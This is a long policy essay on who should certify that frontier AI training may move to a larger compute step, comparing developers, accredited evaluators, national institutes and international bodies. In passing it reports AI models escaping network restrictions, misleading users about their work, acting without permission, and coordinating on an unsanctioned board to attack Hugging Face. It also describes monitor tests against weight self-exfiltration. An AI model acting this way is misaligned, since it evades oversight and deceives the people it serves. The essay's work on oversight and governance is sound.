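# Who Certifies That Frontier AI Training May Move to a Larger Compute Step

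## What is certified at a compute gate, and the three jobs involved

A compute gate is a proposed rule that would cap the amount of computation a developer may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. The cap would rise in steps, each only after somebody has certified that the step is acceptably safe. As of October 2026 no government operates such a gate. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several, mostly as part of a wider plan to halt the largest training runs for a while and then let them grow again under supervision. The certifier could be the developer itself, an officially accredited independent evaluator, a national testing institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a new international body. How well each would do the job depends on what a certifier has to do.

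### Training runs, weights and FLOP

An AI model of the current kind consists of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions or trillions of them in the largest models. A training run sets them automatically: for weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips pass data through the model and adjust the weights to reduce errors in its output. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that engineers cannot edit a particular goal into the weights afterwards, or say with certainty why a model made a given choice, which is one reason to want a safety check. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers also save copies, called checkpoints, during a run, and testers can examine these much as they would a finished model.

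The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures a machine's speed in operations per second. It mentions 10^20 FLOPS as a figure that regulators might apply to a computing cluster. At that speed, with no time lost, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 28 hours and a run of 10^26 FLOP a little under twelve days. Real clusters lose a lot of time, but a certifier who hopes to step in halfway through a run may still have weeks at most.

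Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so training compute serves as a stand-in. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) makes the legal case for using it, arguing that training compute tracks performance, "with occasional surprising leaps", that a developer can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards.

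However, the capability that a given amount of compute can produce rises as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over two years of better algorithms is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). A fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore allow a considerably stronger model in 2028 than in 2026, unless research stopped too. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) also note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that experts disagree on whether to count only the main phase of training or to include later refinement and the computing that a model uses when it answers. A gate needs a fixed rule on this, or developers will move work into whichever phase is not counted.

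### From a halt to the first step

Existing law uses compute thresholds to trigger duties for developers. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Neither rule makes developers wait for approval. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP.

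The drafts for a halt go further, but they set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four name a limit. The four are the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025).

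| Draft | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The strictest and loosest limits are a thousandfold apart. Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 FLOP limit from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a prohibition, but Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it as an initial ceiling whose crossing would trigger closer scrutiny. Older proposals set lower limits. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, the lowest in a 2023 paper that Miotti co-wrote. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their own draft would forbid training another model like it.

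AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, gives the clearest example of how a halt might give way to supervised growth. The US government would first pause improvements to frontier models temporarily, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. It would then replace the pause with rules that let training resume. One version of the rules reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Another, which the group thinks ideal but hard to execute, caps the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company. The group's plan for the United States and China also begins with a pause, which covers all new training runs. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that this pause should be temporary because a permanent one would almost certainly collapse within years or decades,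 and because a longer pause would make it more likely that somebody would build in secret.

Suppose training is halted at 10^25 FLOP. A developer in state A has a model of that size and asks to train one of 10^26 FLOP. State B, a rival with its own developers, has accepted the same cap and will keep to it only if it also believes that A's developer may safely go ahead. Under the limits of Scher and colleagues, the request would fail. Under Miotti's or Aguirre's, it would be a licence application that somebody would have to decide.

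### Testing, review and sign-off

ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the terms used in certification. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Review means considering whether the tests were suitable and adequate, and what their results show about the requirements. A decision follows on whether the object has been shown to meet them, and then an attestation, the formal statement of that decision. At a compute gate, we can conveniently treat the decision and the attestation as one job, sign-off. An attestation carries no legal guarantee of its own, so a law or treaty has to make the sign-off binding.

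In the example, testing might mean asking the existing 10^25 model questions about dangerous pathogens and recording how many it answers correctly. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the analyst Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions does not show that it could help a novice build a weapon. The reviewer works out what the score implies for a model trained with ten times the compute. The reviewer may start from a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Whoever signs off then approves or refuses the larger training run and is accountable for the consequences.

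In practice, an organisation can do some of these jobs without the others. The UK institute tests frontier models, but Scholefield and colleagues quote it as saying that evaluations cannot at present "act as a 'certification' function". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had employee-level access at the developer Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project, and several companies have given it information for a report on frontier risk. This amounts to testing and a fair amount of review, but METR has no power to stop a run. The AI Futures Project would formalise the division by having outside assessors estimate each company's risk while the government sets and enforces a maximum (1% a month in its illustration).

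The three jobs at the gate itself are testing, review and sign-off. Away from the gate, somebody also has to check the certifiers. ISO/IEC call this check accreditation, a formal demonstration that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. An accreditation body does not assess the product itself. ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), a guide from Luxembourg's standards institute, explains that each EU member state appoints one accreditation body, which is non-profit and does not compete with the firms it accredits. These national bodies evaluate one another, so there is no need for an endless series of higher bodies to check them.

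### Who stands behind the signature

ISO/IEC also classify assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. When a provider assesses its own product, its signed statement is a "declaration". When the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user, the statement is a "certification". A middle group consists of customers and those who represent their interests, and ISO/IEC give regulators that protect the public as an example. ISO/IEC have no word for a statement from this group. So if a national institute approved the 10^26 run, its approval would strictly be neither a declaration nor a certification, though most people would call it certification without much harm.

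Under one of ISO/IEC's notes on these definitions, an assessment by an outside firm counts as the provider's self-assessment if the firm acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. A consultancy's assessment is therefore still the developer's own if the developer picks the tests and can suppress the results.

ILNAS prefers independent assessment but accepts self-assessment in two situations. The first is when a product is low in risk and complexity. The second is when a product is new and complex and its maker has more skill than any outside body, provided that an accredited department separate from design, production and sales does the assessment. Frontier models don't fit the first situation, since people who want a safety gate don't think the risk is low. They are closer to the second, because they are new and complex and their makers know them best.

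State B will see all these relationships differently. A citizen of A sees the national institute as separate from the developer, but B sees both as part of the same rival. If the developer is a state project, even the institute's independence in ISO/IEC's sense, freedom from another's control or authority, is in doubt. The AI Futures Project expects that it would be harder for the United States and China to agree on outside auditors than for the United States to appoint them alone.

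### Before, during and after the run

The 10^26 model does not exist when the developer applies, so the certifier can examine only the 10^25 model, the plan for the new run, and the developer as an organisation. ISO/IEC allow for all of these, since the object of an assessment can be a product, a design, a claim or an organisation. Audits under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would likewise cover models, information security and governance practices together. ISO/IEC also distinguish validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, from verification, which confirms that a claim about something past is true. Approval before the run is validation, however much testing supports it, because it relies on a prediction from one model to another with ten times the compute, and that prediction could be wrong even if everyone involved was honest.

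Only approval before training can prevent a dangerous model from being created. Scher and colleagues argue that once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, which is far more invasive. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require an authority's approval before training.

During the run, the certifier can test checkpoints. It might permit the developer to go from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then examine the checkpoint before releasing the rest of the compute. Developers already do something similar themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Seven of the eight proposals would also station inspectors on site. The inspectors would mostly confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, but a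 run that matches the developer's declaration can still produce a dangerous model.

The same limit applies to most of the checks proposed for after training, such as rerunning part of the declared work or demanding a cryptographic proof of training. State B could use them to confirm that A's developer used 10^26 FLOP and no more. Finding out whether the model is safe would take new tests on the trained model itself, and the results can support the next application or undo the last approval. ISO/IEC allow the body that issued a statement to suspend or withdraw it. For a model that has finished training, withdrawal would mean an order to stop using it, but the weights would still exist.

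### Four ways to share out the jobs

The main candidates for certifier differ in how many of the three jobs they do and in who checks them. The row for national institutes draws on *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes that states approve runs themselves while an international agency certifies each state's regulatory system. States without that certificate could not import advanced chips. The other three rows are simplified types.

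| Certifier | Testing | Review | Sign-off | Check on the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test teams | Its own safety staff | Its management | None built in; a regulator may inspect later |
| Accredited independent evaluators | An evaluator | The same evaluator or another | The evaluator, if the law gives its certificate force | An accreditation body |
| National institutes | State A's institute | State A's institute | State A's government | An international body that certifies A's regulation |
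| International body | Its inspectors, or national institutes on its behalf | Its technical staff | A council of member states | The member states |

Actual proposals combine features of different rows. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, would give an international network of national institutes the authority to pause development. Sign-off would then be partly above the state, while most of the expertise would stay within it. State B's standing also differs greatly between rows. With an international body, B may have a vote on the 10^26 run itself. With national institutes, it has at most a say in whether A's regulators are fit to decide. If the developer certifies itself, B gets a declaration from a company in a rival country.

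## The case for certification by the developer

Developers already have an internal process similar to certification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes its members' usual routine in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A company's own staff test whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests those too, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Certification by the developer would make that internal decision the official one at each compute step.

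The Forum wrote about voluntary company policies rather than a compute cap, but its argument also applies to a cap. It says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes, and that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them. This knowledge matters because, according to the Forum, an outsider repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and small changes in wording or settings can alter the result. The developer already has all of these. It also has the records of its earlier training runs, which may be the best available evidence of how a tenfold increase in compute affects a model.

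Few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously, according to the Forum, and experts who know both how to draw out a model's abilities and a field such as biosecurity are scarce. Fully replicating a developer's tests also takes a lot of computing power, which outsiders are short of, whereas a developer about to use 10^26 FLOP on training can set some aside for tests.

Timing also favors certification by the developer. A run may last only weeks, and the developer can test a checkpoint and stop the run the same day it saves the checkpoint. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, describes a control system at OpenAI that cuts off output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order.

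Finally, a developer that certifies itself does not have to share its weights with anyone. The Forum wants outside assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, with weights and training data protected. Auditors are unlikely to protect weights from theft as well as the largest developers can, so each auditor that holds a copy adds another place the weights could be stolen from.

The Forum also says that outside assessment becomes particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a dangerous threshold, and that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in classified fields. A request to train with ten times the compute will often involve such a model. The report is therefore a good argument for letting developers test but a much weaker one for letting them decide alone, and it comes from a body the developers set up.

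### Coordinated pausing, an early design

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme that developers could run among themselves. It has five steps:

1. Somebody tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. This may be the developer, an outside organisation or both.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and restricts access to similar models already in use.
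3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably while a third party oversees the investigation.
5. Somebody decides whether the model and its safeguards have reached a safety threshold. If they have, work resumes.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. They expect that whoever applies the threshold will need to use judgment.

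Under coordinated pausing, a training run continues until a model fails a test, so a developer that tests late or badly keeps training. A compute gate would reverse this default by halting training until somebody approves it. In effect, the gate begins at the fifth step of coordinated pausing, whether or not any model has failed.

Who does which job depends on the version of the scheme. Alaga and Schuett describe four.

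| Version | Who tests | Who verifies compliance | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, under a contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
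| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Only voluntary pausing is fully certification by the developer, and Alaga and Schuett favor it least. Nobody can enforce it, and a developer could, deliberately or not, test its models in a way that keeps them below the danger threshold. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising and think the law should eventually require pauses. The pausing agreement, in which rivals decide together when work may resume, might break antitrust law, and a developer that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

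Verification is harder than the table suggests, because somebody must also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, outsiders audited a different version from the one it released. One remedy Alaga and Schuett propose is to compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from the weights.

### How a developer builds its safety case

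Whoever certifies the move, the developer has to explain why it can safely proceed, and a safety case is the established way to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers decisions to develop one, including training. A compute gate needs the broader definition because the decision comes before there is a new model to deploy.

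OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training on 28 September 2026, calling for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is a later phase of training, in which the model attempts tasks and graders reward success. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

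According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, OpenAI looks for faulty tasks on which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* adds that the run should be blocked if the model recognises tests too often. For containment, OpenAI uses checkpoints of its own models to attack the sealed environments in which models work and find the gaps. For monitoring, systems watch for misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

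Once the case exists, an employee from another team looks for flaws in it, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims. If a new finding, such as a security hole, undermines the case, the company should immediately start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

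OpenAI has separated testing, review and sign-off, but the people who can refuse a run all work for the company that wants it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would extend the veto to board members and technical staff. He thinks the measures are well worth adopting but doubts that even all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

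The guidelines would also need to apply earlier in training to serve as a compute gate. They cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could finish pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, before the documentation was due. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, but neither of these is a move to a larger training run.

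### What developers did when safety was costly

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, in the same week that the guidelines appeared. Its researchers found that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by thezvi. The model more often misled users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

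OpenAI did refuse to release the model, but it had already trained it, and it hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. The episode is therefore not an example of a developer refusing a training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal course, since the model would not have been good for users. When a fault makes the product worse, safety and commercial interest both favor withholding it, so we learn little from this episode about what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but also excellent.

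OpenAI's pauses in training are closer to what a gate would require. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. No gate required either pause, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume.

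Anthropic came even closer to refusing a compute step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any security incident.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capability, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

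The argument for the change is respectable, since a careful developer that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. The six-week delay also suggests that Anthropic will still slow down at times. But the change is awkward for certification by the developer, because the company that had to meet the standard could also rewrite it. A compute cap would relieve some of the pressure to do so by binding competitors too. It would also add a new pressure, since the first developer certified to move to the larger step would gain a lead.

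### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to "self-police" AI development (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

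The Accord therefore adds reviewers but leaves sign-off with the company. A signatory whose auditor objected to a training run could go ahead without breaching a legally enforceable duty. Signatories also have a good deal of freedom in how they meet their commitments. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that it had chosen itself, for a first round of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the Accord. OpenAI says the assessors' work is "complementing our safety cases", which is close to the Forum's view of the role of outsiders.

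OpenAI has since proposed something nearer to a gate, arguing on 30 November 2026 that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play, InfoCom notes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify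 OpenAI's published figures because the figures come from its internal code.

### Writing the evidence without signing

Suppose a developer in State A declares its 10^26 run safe. State B receives the same declaration whether the tests were thorough or careless. An honest developer with safe models and a negligent developer would both approve every run, so outsiders would have no refusals to check.

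Reports from inside OpenAI make this worry more than theoretical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release dates. Other accounts are disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) records the company's reply that the team remains. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety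 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. An outsider can hardly settle such disputes, and a rival government would be even less able to.

Defenders of the developer's role can answer by proposing that the developer run the tests and write the safety case, while somebody else reviews it and decides. This would preserve nearly all the developer's advantages in knowledge, computing and timing. According to the Forum's own report, outside reviewers can rerun the results that fall close to a threshold, ask whether each test measures what it is supposed to measure, and trace the reasoning from results to conclusion. One fault to look for is treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Alaga and Schuett's legally required version divides the work in a similar way,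 except that an auditor also runs the tests.

I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, but the reviewer would still be relying on a file that the developer assembled. The Forum warns that such documents describe how safeguards are designed to work, not how they work in practice, and that reviewers who cannot run their own tests will miss ways around the safeguards that dedicated attackers would find. If the developer left out a worrying result, the reviewer could not tell from the file that anyone had run the test. A regulator short of experts might hand the reviewing back to the developer's employees, much as US aviation regulators did at Boeing. A reviewer with the power to refuse a run therefore needs to be able to run some tests itself or have someone other than the developer run them.

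## The case for accredited independent evaluators

If someone other than the developer has to run at least some of the tests, the natural candidates are organisations that already evaluate advanced models for the companies that build them, such as METR and Apollo Research. Large commercial firms do similar work on other products. If an organisation of this kind were accredited, and a law gave its certificate force, it could handle testing, review and sign-off.

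### What outside evaluators can offer

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that a private evaluator can handle a difficult inquiry into a frontier system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. About six weeks later, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

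METR was investigating a past event. It used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Six weeks is also longer than the roughly twelve days that a run of 10^26 FLOP might take. An evaluator that hopes to check a run while it is under way needs its staff, software and permissions in place before the run starts.

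Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make the fullest argument for private evaluators in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They point out that publishing more information cannot settle whether a developer is careful, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Other industries let independent auditors see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts, and security testers access to their networks, on controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that companies do not assess themselves, and partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility.

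Independence from the state matters a good deal at a compute gate, because State A may want its developer to reach 10^26 FLOP first, and a government institute that refused the run would be going against its own government. A private evaluator has less to fear from refusing, at least if A's government cannot easily cancel its licence. However, State B would still notice that the evaluator's staff are subject to A's laws.

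Competition among evaluators would help too. If A has accredited four of them, no single organisation's backlog holds up every application, and two can test the same model by different methods. But a developer might hire whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. A regulator at a gate could go further and assign the evaluator itself, so that evaluators would still compete on methods but no longer compete to please developers.

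Evaluators are scarce, though, and the companies under audit often lure away the few people who combine technical and governance knowledge (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits but does not intend to conduct any. To address the shortage, he proposes mixed teams drawn from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. Such teams could work for examining a company's procedures, but they seem less likely to help with the hardest question at a gate, which is what a model's results imply about a model ten times larger, since people from an accounting firm have no experience of it.

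*Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which might gain from mandatory audits. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it comes partly from interested parties, as the Frontier Model Forum's argument for internal testing did.

### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify more confidence than others, but a reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell whether the auditors spent a week testing or a year investigating. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous verification that can withstand attempts at deception.

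| Level | What the auditor examines | How far the conclusion depends on the company's word | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, over a limited period | Heavily | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | The company's risks as a whole, with more access to non-public information | Less | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
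| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Less again | Not yet feasible; a subject for research |
| AAL-4 | The same, continuously | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible; a subject for research |

AAL-1 corresponds to the best outside testing that developers commission today. According to Brundage and colleagues, private contracts that outsiders rarely see usually set the terms of this testing, and the developer can influence its timing, its scope and how much of it becomes public.

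AAL-2 widens the audit from a system to a company. A model can do harm without reaching a customer, for instance if someone steals its weights or employees use it internally with weak controls. An auditor who tests only the model would miss both risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning the auditor treats one component as if it represented the whole.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach to every finding the conditions under which it holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and constant automated checks on whatever changes fastest. A certificate for a compute step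 could likewise hold only while the developer keeps the security arrangements that the evaluator saw, and lapse if a checkpoint shows abilities not predicted in the safety case.

### Which level a gate would need

AAL-1 is too low for any gate. A's regulator would learn something about the 10^25 model, but the application is for a run that has not begun, and the safety of that run depends largely on the developer's security, monitoring and willingness to stop. AAL-2 covers these, so it is a plausible minimum for a purely domestic gate, where the regulator could also demand documents and punish a company that lied.

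An international gate needs more assurance. State B cannot search the developer's offices or prosecute its executives, and B's main fear is that the developer has hidden a bad result, perhaps with the knowledge of A's government. Only AAL-4, the top level, would rule that out. Kahn describes it as "treaty grade" assurance, sufficient for international agreements on AI safety.

So the assurance level that an international gate would need does not exist yet. States that agreed on a gate now would have to accept AAL-2 audits and compensate with other measures, such as smaller compute steps or inspectors from both sides. This is a serious weakness in the case for private evaluators, but a national institute or an international body would share it, since either would need the same techniques to catch a deceptive developer. A halt in training would give researchers time to develop them.

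Even an AAL-4 audit would not fully settle whether training may move to a larger compute step. The levels measure how far outsiders can trust a developer's claims about itself, but an honest developer can still be wrong about its next model. Evaluators would have to judge the developer's prediction on its merits, and access to the company's secrets would help them only up to a point.

### Testing the developer's claims

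In September 2026, Apollo Research proposed embedding evaluators within the company, with access similar to an employee's, to try to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims.

Suppose that A's developer claims its monitoring would catch the 10^25 model in at least 95% of attempts to copy its own weights out of the company's network. The evaluators build a hundred such attempts, run them inside a sealed copy of the system, and count how many the monitor misses. If it misses twenty, the claim is false and the safety case that relies on it needs to be revised. If it misses none, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3%, provided that the attempts are independent and resemble those the model would really make. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one attempt in a thousand, they would need roughly 3,000 attempts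 without a miss.

When evaluators work from claims at a gate, the developer must commit to something definite enough to be wrong, and the evaluators know what they have to do before the deadline. A regulator can also act more easily on a false claim than on a general impression that the company is careless.

The weakness is that the developer writes the claims. A company that knows its model behaves badly under some condition can avoid making any claim about it, and every claim it does make may pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check company claims, set their own measures and criteria, and compare the company's practices with outside standards. The authority that runs a compute gate should probably set a list of claims that every application must contain. The evaluators could then add to the list, and a developer that declined to make a required claim would fail at once.

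### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have begun to promise this kind of access. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions and asked for legislation. The Decoder reports that he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft before they enter service, so the proposal concerned the release of finished models, not permission to train them.

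In September Amodei followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: embedded third-party evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), and OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors two months later. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted that Amodei was right, without promising to admit evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have accepted an external auditor under the White House Accord, which is a looser commitment than embedding evaluators.

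Embedded evaluators would solve much of the timing problem, because they could examine a checkpoint as soon as the developer saved it. But the commitment to admit them gives them no power over the run. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can replace them the next year, and Anthropic has already abandoned one voluntary pledge, to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. At a gate, the licence for the run would have to give evaluators the right to be there.

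### Who licenses the evaluator

State B and the public cannot judge an evaluator's competence directly. They can instead rely on accreditation, under which an authority licenses the evaluator, the licence can be withdrawn, and somebody is liable if the evaluator clears a run it should have stopped. California and Illinois enacted parts of such a system in 2026.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of failings such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The company being assessed may pay the organisation, but the payment cannot depend on the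 result.

The companion law covers a wider group of auditors but requires less of them. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law must first join a public registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency does not have to test an auditor's competence before registering it. But registered auditors must staff each audit with people who have the necessary skills, and they may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the enacted text bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer it to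 the Attorney General.

Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no earlier state law had required frontier developers to retain an independent auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by moving work into a later phase of training.

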